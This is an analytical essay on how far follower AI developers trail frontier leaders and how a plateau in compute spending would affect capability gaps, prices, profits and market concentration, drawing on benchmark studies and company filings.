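The best measurements of the lag concern open-weight models, most of them from Chinese companies with far less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The time between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025.

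That method favors the followers because it counts a model as having caught up if it is plausibly as good. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. Its researchers think even six months may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't train for, and leading companies don't release all their best models.

An evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro illustrates the first problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put it eight months behind on tests chosen in advance, two of them non-public. The model matched GPT-5.5's 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on CAISI's private programming test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the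 forum LessWrong, likewise found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may not be real, because testers often run open models through outside providers that may not run them well.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own tests to measure models' hacking ability. The leading open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 separate tasks, it matched models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on company networks, which require long chains of steps, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025.

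These tests do show the gap narrowing, but they cover only one field, and the longer lag comes from a small number of simulated networks. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warned that its results don't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps that two closed models made in April. A later summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3's lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October.

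Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat the leading American models in one evaluator's tests of web-page programming, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it was well behind the leaders at hacking in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Testers asked the models to exploit 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models gained full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

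The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation for the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill. The test results fit this explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into training for hacking.

Epoch AI's data also allow a rough check on Ho's estimate. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, scored nearly as high with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25. If methods improve 3× a year, as assumed in the earlier example, the delay accounts for a factor of 1.7 in compute. A factor of nearly 7 remains for distillation, Moonshot's own better methods, and training aimed at benchmarks. Excluding benchmark training,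 the remaining saving is larger than the one Ho attributes to distillation only if that training contributed little, which can't be determined from these figures.

### Copying and withholding in a plateau

A leader with a flat budget would test fewer ideas at new scales, so followers would have fewer large-scale results to learn from. Once they reached the leader's scale, they would have none. They would then need to run more experiments of their own, while also spending more of their budgets on matching the leader's final runs.

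However, the slowdown makes copying more effective for followers that are still behind. Suppose a follower is six months behind in both compute and methods. On the old trend, with compute growing 5× a year and methods improving 3×, the leader's effective compute grows 3.9-fold in six months. In a plateau it grows 2.1-fold, so the same delay would leave the follower about half as far behind in effective compute. If slower growth in research compute also slowed the leader's search for better methods, the gap would be smaller still.

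Leaders could respond by keeping their best models to themselves or to selected customers. Followers can't distil a model they can't use, which may be why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. Short of that, leaders can make their models' outputs harder to collect. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic's claim that new safeguards have cut the amount of data distillers take by 90–99%.

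Whether such a cut is enough depends on where in that range it falls. If a follower could previously collect 100 billion tokens, a 90% cut would leave 10 billion, more than twice what DeepSeek needed to distil R1. A 99% cut would leave 1 billion, a quarter of what DeepSeek needed. Followers can also switch to another leader's model, and they need only one leader with weaker defences. IBTimes UK cites anonymous sources who claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its protections, but no public evidence confirms this.

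A developer that withholds its best model and sells only its second-best also gives up revenue and risks losing customers to a competitor. Withholding would be hardest if the plateau came from disappointing returns or a borrowing limit. A leader that had chosen to limit its spending, and still had money, could keep its best model private for longer.

### AI-assisted research

A private model would still help the leader's own research. If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, a company with ten times the compute can run ten times as many of them. Ho calls the present gains noticeable at most but expects them to matter more within a few years. The leaders could then pull further ahead in capability even if the compute gap stayed the same.

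Amodei claimed in his September essay that this had begun, and in November an outside group reported that Anthropic's pace of development had doubled in a year. Neither separates the effect of AI from that of Anthropic's spending on compute, which was also rising fast and would have sped up research by itself.

A faster pace becomes a self-sustaining loop only if each new model speeds up research enough to produce the next one at least as quickly, without extra compute. OpenAI's spending is a reason to doubt that this will happen. Its $4.5bn of research compute outside final training runs went largely to experiments and data generation, and even a system that writes code instantly has to wait for experiments to finish.

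Suppose half of a project's time goes to work that AI can do ten times faster, and the other half to waiting for experiments. The whole project then runs 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would run only twice as fast. During a spending plateau, cheaper hardware would speed up research by only about 22% a year if research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes.

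AI could loosen this limit by choosing better experiments or running them at a smaller scale. But small experiments can mislead, as Sanderson and colleagues found with the methods that made their smallest models worse. The limit makes endless acceleration less likely, but a large one-off gain is still possible.

Such a gain would give leaders a lasting advantage only if followers could not copy the resulting methods. Suppose AI doubles the speed at which a leader improves its methods, making them 9× more efficient each year instead of 3×. If followers learn each method six months late, their efficiency disadvantage rises from 1.7× to 3× and stays there. A follower that doubles its spending every year would offset that increase in nine to ten months.

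If the leader keeps its methods secret and followers continue at 3× a year, the disadvantage triples annually. A follower that doubled its spending every year would halve the compute gap annually but still fall further behind in effective compute, by a factor of 1.5 a year.

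## How a compute gap shows up in capabilities

A leader with ten times a follower's compute may have a model that is slightly better, or one that can do work the follower's model cannot. The size of this capability gap depends on how quickly capability rises with compute and on how researchers measure capability. It also determines how much followers would gain from catching up during a spending plateau.

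### Access and performance effects

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a model that could classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to cheaper computing and better algorithms. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

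where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts that money into compute, and f_a converts the compute into performance. Both functions improve over time. Any given level of performance therefore gets cheaper, and more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Any given budget also buys a better model than before, which they call the performance effect.

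Suppose a model gains a new capability once its performance passes a certain level. The largest investor reaches that level first, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually an individual. By the time the individual has the capability, the performance effect has raised the largest investor's model well past that level, so that investor still has the best model.

This argument assumes everyone's spending is constant, so it already describes a plateau that leaders and followers share. The leader stays ahead by a fixed ratio of compute. In Pilz and colleagues' analysis, the lead widens only when large investors raise their spending faster than others and keep some of their better methods and chips to themselves. A plateau removes the faster spending growth.

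How much a lead matters also depends on the task. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader can barely improve on them and followers catch up easily. Other abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, appear abruptly as language models grow. If a leader has just passed the point where an ability appears, even a small compute gap can leave a follower without it. The curves in the paper are conceptual and don't show how much a tenfold compute gap changes performance.

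### Diminishing returns to compute

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, put numbers on the relationship. They argue that "meek" models, built on small budgets, will approach the performance of the best ones because extra compute buys less and less. They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. With C as training compute in FLOP, the lowest loss a developer can reach is about

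L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

More compute can't reduce the loss below 1.7, because the next word of a text isn't always predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

| Follower and leader | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Difference | Tokens needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
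| 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP | 1.991 | 1.904 | 0.087 | about 30 |
| 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP | 1.800 | 1.770 | 0.030 | about 88 |

The compute gap is 10× in both rows, but the difference in loss is only a third as large in the second row. At the larger scale, the leader's model typically gives the correct token a probability 3% higher than the follower's does, compared with 9% at the smaller scale. The last column, calculated with another formula from the paper, gives the average amount of ordinary text an ideal observer would need to decide which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error.

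To see how the gap develops, Gundlach and colleagues compare a leader with a developer that spends $1,000 on every model. Hardware improves 1.4× a year and algorithms 2.8× for both, so the small developer's effective compute grows 3.92× a year. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, which makes its effective compute grow 14×. If both start from $1,000, the leader pulls away at first, and the difference in loss peaks after

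t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years.

From then on the difference in loss shrinks, even though the compute gap keeps growing. After ten years the leader has over 300,000 times the small developer's compute, but the difference has fallen from 0.20 at its peak to 0.09. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the difference peaks after about ten years.

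According to an appendix to the paper, the difference in loss hardly changes if the leaders' growth slows or stops after five years. The formula gives a difference of 0.06 after ten years instead of 0.09. The effect of a plateau on this measure is small because the leaders' extra spending was already lowering their loss very little.

The evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, the best models costing $0.50–1 per million tokens quickly approached the best models at any price. But that compares what models cost to use, not what they cost to train. When Gundlach and colleagues used model size as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

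Loss may also be a poor guide to what models can do. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that has learned arithmetic may have only a slightly lower average loss than one that hasn't. The formula also assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to models that learn by trial and error or from data that other models generate, as current ones increasingly do.

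### Bounded and unbounded measures

All three researchers later worked with Fogelson, Brown and colleagues on *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which found that whether a lasting compute gap produces a lasting capability gap depends on the measure. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so a leader's and a follower's scores converge toward that maximum even if the leader outspends the follower forever. On a measure with no maximum, the gap can persist or keep growing.

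The gap vanishes on an unbounded measure only if that measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Squaring compute, for example from 10^26 to 10^52 FLOP, raises this double logarithm by only 0.69.

If the leader's compute grows by a factor of b each year and the follower's by a smaller factor of a, the logarithms of their compute rise along straight lines with different slopes and keep moving apart. The ratio between the logarithms approaches ln b / ln a, so taking the logarithm again leaves a difference that approaches a constant. A capability gap therefore disappears over time only if the measure of capability flattens out even more than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

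The paper illustrates the distinction with two software engineers who use AI agents. The first has to check the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be correct as often as possible. Because the success rate can't exceed 100%, this engineer eventually notices little difference between the largest models and much cheaper ones. The second wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with acceptable reliability. Tasks can always be longer, so the second engineer keeps benefiting from larger models.

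METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of software tasks by how long they take human experts. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Fogelson and colleagues imagine a frontier model and a meek one that both start level with GPT-4 in March 2023. The frontier model's time horizon doubles every seven months, and the meek model follows the same path at 55% of the speed.

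By Fogelson and colleagues' formulas, the difference between the frontier and meek models' success rates on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls below 3 points by spring 2033. By then the frontier model's task length would be about 14,000 hours and the meek model's 67. They call these figures stylised estimates, not forecasts.

The same problem appears in error rates within a single benchmark. By the formula above, halving a model's errors takes roughly 90 times as much compute, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute makes about 1.4 times as many errors at any scale. If the leader fails on 7% of questions, the follower fails on 10%, and the gap is easy to see in a benchmark score. If the leader fails on 0.07%, the follower fails on 0.1%, and the scores look the same. Someone who asks a few questions a day would not notice the difference, but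 a company that runs millions of tasks without supervision would have about 40% more failures to deal with if it used the follower's model.

### When the leaders' spending is flat

Both papers assume that frontier developers keep outspending everyone else. Fogelson and colleagues note that the compute gap might shrink if revenue stopped justifying larger budgets, but they leave that case open. The outcome depends on whether followers also stop increasing their budgets.

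If both sides' budgets are flat, the compute gap stays constant, and the capability gap vanishes on any measure that grows more slowly than the logarithm of compute. This includes more measures than before, when a measure had to grow more slowly than the logarithm of that logarithm. If a measure grows exactly as fast as the logarithm, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, so a constant compute gap produces a constant gap in points.

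The capabilities index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) behaves roughly like this. It combines many benchmarks into one scale with no maximum, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If the whole rise came from effective compute growing 15× a year (5× from training compute and 3× from algorithms), a tenfold compute gap would equal about 12 points. During a shared spending plateau, the gap would stay at about 12 points, while the leaders' yearly gain would fall below 8.

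If the leaders' budgets stay flat and followers keep raising theirs, the gap closes on every measure that depends only on effective compute, whether or not the measure is bounded. The table below takes a leader at 10^27 FLOP and a follower at 10^26 and shows where they would be after three years. The last column uses an estimate from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) that task length grows in proportion to compute^0.454. At the start, the leader's loss is 0.030 lower than the follower's, and its task length is 2.8 times as long.

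| Growth over the three years | Compute gap | Difference in loss | Leader's advantage in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's compute grows 5× a year; follower doubles its spending | 47× | 0.016 | 5.8× |
| Both grow their compute 5× a year | 10× | 0.009 | 2.8× |
| Both budgets are flat | 10× | 0.015 | 2.8× |
| Leader's budget is flat; follower doubles its spending | 1.25× | 0.001 | 1.1× |

The difference in loss falls in all four cases, even when the compute gap almost quintuples. It falls further when both sides grow quickly than when both stop raising their budgets, because rapid growth brings them to the flat part of the curve sooner. Task length distinguishes the cases much better, since the leader's advantage doubles in three years without a plateau but nearly disappears with one. Followers may therefore be catching up on benchmarks without catching up on long tasks.

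The table assumes that both developers use compute equally well, but actual developers vary widely. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much benchmark performance developers get from a given amount of compute. By its estimates, DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft is 60.5 times as efficient. Among individual models from ten major developers, those at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A follower with as much compute as the leader could therefore be well ahead or well behind in capabilities.

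Some of this variation probably comes from factors other than skill. The method attributes to efficiency any performance that compute does not explain, so distillation and training aimed at benchmarks would both raise a developer's efficiency figure. Differences in compute are also much larger than differences in efficiency. Models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th.

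### Task length when compute growth slows

A plateau would slow the leaders' own progress as well as narrowing their lead. Whitfill and colleagues estimate by how much, in three steps.

1. Task length depends on effective compute.
2. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute.
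3. Task length and total research compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. If training and experiments keep constant shares of that compute, both rates can be steady only if task length is proportional to effective compute raised to a fixed power.

Together these steps make the growth rate of task length proportional to the growth rate of compute, where each rate is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. When growth in training compute slows from 5× to 1.49× a year, its rate falls to about a quarter of its earlier value (ln 1.49 / ln 5 ≈ 0.25), so task length takes about four times as long to double.

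The doubling time before a plateau depends on the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives seven months for the original 2019–2025 trend. The LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days on METR's newer tasks, compared with 165 days on the old ones. In a plateau, a four-month doubling time would become about sixteen months, and a seven-month doubling time about 28. A leader whose model can do eight-hour tasks would need a year and a half to reach tasks that take a month of working time (167 hours) at the four-month pace, and almost six years at the sixteen-month pace.

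To test the theory, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use essentially the same algorithms and differ only in scale, so task length plotted against compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line. The researchers estimated most task lengths from other benchmarks. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark.

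The lines levelled off slightly at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its larger Llama models on the same data as the smaller ones, which is not the best use of extra compute. After a correction for this, the single slope explained 95%. It also implied that algorithms improve 3.5× a year, close to the 3× in the earlier examples, but the interval ran from about 2× to 37×. Two model families are limited evidence, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

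The assumption about algorithms matters more for the forecast. If only experimental compute limits progress, adding human or AI researchers doesn't speed it up, which rules out the self-sustaining loop of AI-assisted research discussed in the previous section. The table shows how a four-month doubling time changes under three assumptions.

| Algorithmic progress in a plateau | Growth rate of task length, compared with before | New doubling time |
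|---|---|---|
| Slows as much as compute does | 25% | 16 months |
| Depends on compute and staff, and staff numbers still grow 1.6× a year | 34% | 12 months |
| Continues at 3× a year | 55% | 7 months |

The second row uses a version of the model from an appendix to the paper, with figures for OpenAI. The third row assumes that methods keep improving at the old rate regardless of research budgets. AI systems that did useful research could push the doubling time below seven months.

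Some evidence favours the first row. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that most of the measured gains come from methods that help more at larger scale. Developers at the compute frontier have gained a factor of tens of thousands from these methods, while developers of small models have gained at a rate closer to that of hardware improvements. Limits on compute could therefore substantially slow algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, and capabilities stagnate if compute stops growing. But it also suggests that developers short of compute might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic researchers already do.

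However, task length has doubled faster since 2023 than it did over the whole period from 2019, while training compute for frontier models has grown at a steady 5× a year since 2020. Something besides larger training runs must have contributed, and reasoning training is an obvious candidate. A plateau would not necessarily slow those gains by three quarters, so sixteen months is best treated as a pessimistic estimate for the leaders, not a central one.

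Whitfill and colleagues also applied their model to OpenAI's own projections from 2025, in which the company's compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Models that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and models that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years late. More ambitious milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the slight levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, even models that complete week-long tasks half the time would arrive seven years late instead of two. The slowdown has not started yet. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×.

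A follower with a constant compute gap falls further behind in time when both budgets plateau. A tenfold gap corresponds to one and a half doublings of task length, which is a lag of six months if task length doubles every four months and two years if it doubles every sixteen months.

However, equal ratios of task length do not always mean equal differences in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take two minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A leader's 2.8-fold advantage might therefore reflect a large or small difference in ability, depending on the length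 of the tasks.

Predictions for very long tasks are the least certain. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect that difficulty will keep rising with length at the same rate beyond the present range. If it rises more slowly, leaders could learn to complete much longer tasks during a plateau with little extra compute, and if it rises faster, their progress could stall.

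## Competition among more developers at the frontier

If followers reach the leaders' scale during a spending plateau, customers will have more models of similar quality to choose from. Frontier models might then become a commodity, which people buy on price because it hardly matters who made it. Rivals can undercut any developer that charges more than the cost of answering one more question, so prices fall towards that cost. Sales at that price don't recover any of the money developers have already spent on training.

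Investors have worried about competition among frontier developers for some time. In 2025 the investment firm Bond Capital wrote that general-purpose language models resembled "commodity businesses with venture-scale burn", according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*. Anthropic was then earning revenue at a rate of $3bn a year, and a year later it earned almost four times that amount in a single quarter.

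In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong argues that if the best model's lead over the others has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. He was using the Epoch Capabilities Index, the unbounded scale described in the previous section. The index has no natural zero, so a lead expressed as a percentage of the score means little, and how long leads last is more informative.

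### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then until June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest in that period, for 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* concluded that competition had become much fiercer.

These figures treat each model separately, though, and one OpenAI model often replaced another in the lead. OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1 led for a total of 194 days. According to the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's models led again from April to November 2025, and from December 2025 until at least June 2026. Google interrupted this run twice, for about three weeks each time.

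OpenAI's lead was often tiny, however. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The top few developers were therefore already close to equal while their budgets were still rising. By Epoch AI's average, the best open-weight models were 8 points behind, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

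A spending plateau would slow progress, so each model would stay on top for longer. The best score now rises about 2 points in seven weeks. At roughly 8 points a year, the earlier estimate for a plateau, the same gain would take about 12 weeks. But every additional developer at frontier scale would release its own models, which would shorten the leads again.

### Prices and running costs

The price of a fixed level of capability falls quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most a year behind the frontier, which makes it hard to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can run the model, and competition among these companies keeps the price down.

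The leaders have been cutting prices too. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. But Anthropic also says it preserved its margins, and its accounts support this. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the document American companies publish before selling shares to the public, was filed in October 2026. It shows that Anthropic earned $16.3bn in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4bn on serving paying customers. The company therefore kept 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier.

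Anthropic's customers were therefore paying nearly seven times what it cost to serve them. OpenAI's comparable margin was only about 30% in late 2025, but that estimate includes the cost of serving free users, which was almost half of its serving costs. Without free users, the margin would have been around 65%. Anthropic's figure excludes most of the cost of free access, as well as marketing and the fees it pays to companies that resell its models. After marketing and those fees, Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue.

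Even cheap models may sell for well above what they cost to run. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* divided the hourly price of a chip by the number of input tokens it can process in an hour. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, the estimated cost was 2 to 6 cents per million tokens, while DeepSeek charged 43 cents. The estimate assumes the chips are kept busy and covers only processing prompts, which costs less than generating answers.

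A shortage of compute probably explains part of these margins. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and a company that can't serve all its customers gains nothing by undercutting its rivals. That may change once suppliers deliver the capacity in Anthropic's five largest computing contracts, which will then cost an estimated $103bn a year on average, more than twice the company's annualized revenue in mid-2026. If demand fell short, Anthropic would still owe the fixed payments and do better to sell spare capacity cheaply than leave it idle. A plateau caused by weak demand would therefore put much more pressure on prices than one caused by a chip shortage.

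Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicts that customers will pay more in total even as the cost of AI keeps falling, because investors will eventually want a return. Total spending will rise only if customers use much more AI or keep paying extra for the best models.

### Earning back the cost of development

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of whether a model pays for itself. It counts everything OpenAI sold between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December.

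| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6bn |
| Computing to serve users | $4bn |
| Staff who ran the products | $1bn |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5bn |
| Legal, office and administration | $0.2bn |
| Research and development in the four months before release | $5bn |

OpenAI roughly broke even on running its products. After computing costs alone, it had $2bn left, or 40% of the $5bn it had spent on research in the four months before GPT-5 came out. Sevilla and colleagues call the comparison illustrative because there is no clean rule for assigning research to particular models. Some of the $5bn will have helped later models, and some earlier work on reasoning models helped GPT-5.

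On these figures, a model's total profit depends heavily on how long it leads. Suppose a model costs $5bn to develop and brings in $1.5bn a month while it leads, of which $1bn pays for serving, leaving a monthly profit of $0.5bn. Once a better model appears, that profit halves every three months, adding $2.2bn in total after the lead ends. The last column shows the result if competition cuts prices by 20% and usage stays the same.

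| Time at the top | Total profit after serving costs | Share of development cost | Share with prices 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | $3.0bn | 59% | 24% |
| 4 months | $4.2bn | 83% | 33% |
| 12 months | $8.2bn | 163% | 65% |

The model breaks even if it leads for just under six months. If prices are 20% lower, it has to lead for almost 21 months, because the cut removes 60% of the profit. The developer would have to sell two and a half times as much to make up for the cut.

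Anthropic's accounts for 2026 look better than this. In the first half of the year it had $13.9bn left after serving costs, and research cost about $9.7bn. The research figure is implied by a margin calculation in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* that counts half of research spending as a cost of sales. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1bn, in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, though it still had an operating loss of $693m over the six months. TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* attributes most of the much larger net loss to an accounting charge for securities that convert into shares.

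These profits depend on a constant supply of new models. Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic would lose much of its income if it stopped developing models while its rivals continued, whereas a software company can sell a finished product for years.

A plateau could nevertheless make leaders more profitable at first. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have claimed that each model earns back its own costs, and that their companies lose money only because the next model costs much more. Suppose each model earns 1.5 times its development cost a year later. If development spending grows 3.5× a year, the company takes in 43 cents for every dollar it spends on development. If spending stays flat, it takes in $1.50. Competition would have to cut each model's earnings by a third to wipe out that profit.

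### Why sales could stay concentrated

Anthropic's models have not led Epoch AI's index for more than a day since September 2024, but the company's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8bn, an annual rate of $67bn. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70bn in September, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios. These figures show that two companies can each sell on a very large scale while neither has a lasting technical lead, though they do not measure market share.

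In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argue that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. Training is a large one-time cost, while each additional user costs little. Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition among models behind the frontier. Their *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) describes fierce competition among the leading developers too, but warns that one of them could still come to dominate the market, or that companies could use their control of chips or cloud services to do so.

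A plateau would loosen the limit that training costs place on the number of frontier developers. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why some industries stay concentrated however large they get. When companies compete by spending more on quality, a bigger market leads to bigger budgets instead of more companies. If AI models earn $60bn a year after serving costs, and staying competitive costs each developer $20bn a year, the market can support three developers. If both figures triple, it still supports three. But if earnings triple while the cost of staying competitive remains at $20bn, it can support nine, or four if the extra competition halves total earnings.

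Leaders would keep their other advantages. A large customer base keeps expensive chips busy, and handling many requests together lowers the cost of each. Distribution also favours established companies. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A follower without such partners would need its own sales force. But Amazon and Google also develop competing models, so they could use the same customer relationships to replace Anthropic.

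The evidence for customer lock-in is weaker. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express) reports that Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much by September 2026. That shows rapid adoption, but those customers may still be able to leave. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and that many have no long-term contract.

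Customers may already be reacting to changes in model quality. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 150% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then by 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth partly to Anthropic's models comparing less well with OpenAI's, though he also mentions complaints about data retention and possible seasonal effects. Switching might get harder if models learn continuously from a customer's documents and ways of working, because a new supplier's model would have to learn them from scratch.

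Small differences in quality can also justify large differences in price when the work is valuable. Suppose a task costs $5 to run, and each failure takes an hour of an engineer's time, worth $100. At the failure rates from the previous section, 7% for the leader and 10% for the follower, the leader's model saves $3 per task, so it is worth paying 60% more for. If a plateau lets the follower narrow the compute gap from 10× to 1.25×, the saving falls to about 25 cents. The leader's advantage is larger in markets where the second-best model earns almost nothing. For example, a trading firm makes no profit from a price error it spots a moment too late.

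### What leaders would do with the money

If leaders stopped raising their compute budgets while revenue kept growing, they would have money to spend elsewhere. The most immediate use for their existing chips is to serve more customers. At most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. Moving a tenth of the total from research to serving would increase Anthropic's serving capacity by more than a third, though the company would probably have to lower prices to sell all of it. OpenAI could also earn more from users who pay nothing. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that advertising could add $2–15bn a year without any new users.

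A leading developer that used its compute for experiments would earn less now but might find methods that followers can't easily copy. This would suit a leader that expects larger training runs to pay off again later. If spending plateaued because returns were disappointing, investors would be more likely to demand profits.

Leaders could also buy their rivals. Anthropic had $132bn in cash and investments in June 2026, almost 200 times what MiniMax and Zhipu probably spent on compute in 2025. It could afford most AI start-ups, but competition authorities might block a purchase, and Beijing would be unlikely to let an American company buy a leading Chinese developer. Leaders could not buy out Google or Meta. Hiring a follower's best researchers or reserving scarce chips for years ahead is easier than buying a small competitor and could weaken it almost as much.

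Rules with fixed costs would also favour large companies. If a law required $50m of safety testing a year, the cost would equal 1% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 but 35% of what MiniMax spent in 2025. A leading company that lobbied for such a law might sincerely believe in it and still benefit. The law Amodei has proposed exempts smaller companies, which doesn't fit a plan to burden followers, but it would start to apply to them as they caught up.

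### Whether a smaller lead would restart the race

A shorter lead makes each large training run less rewarding, as the recovery example shows. But a leader that stops investing may lose customers to a rival that keeps investing, so companies may keep spending even when they would all be better off stopping.

Suppose two developers share $10bn of yearly profit equally, and a larger training run costs $3bn. If the developer with the better model gets 90% of the profit, training one alone leaves it with $6bn instead of $5bn. If both train one, they split the profit equally again and keep $2bn each. Both still have reason to train, because a developer that holds back while its rival trains gets only $1bn. If the better model brings in only 60% of the profit, training alone leaves $3bn, so both do better by not training. With these costs and profits, the race to train larger models resumes when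 the leading developer's share is above 80%.

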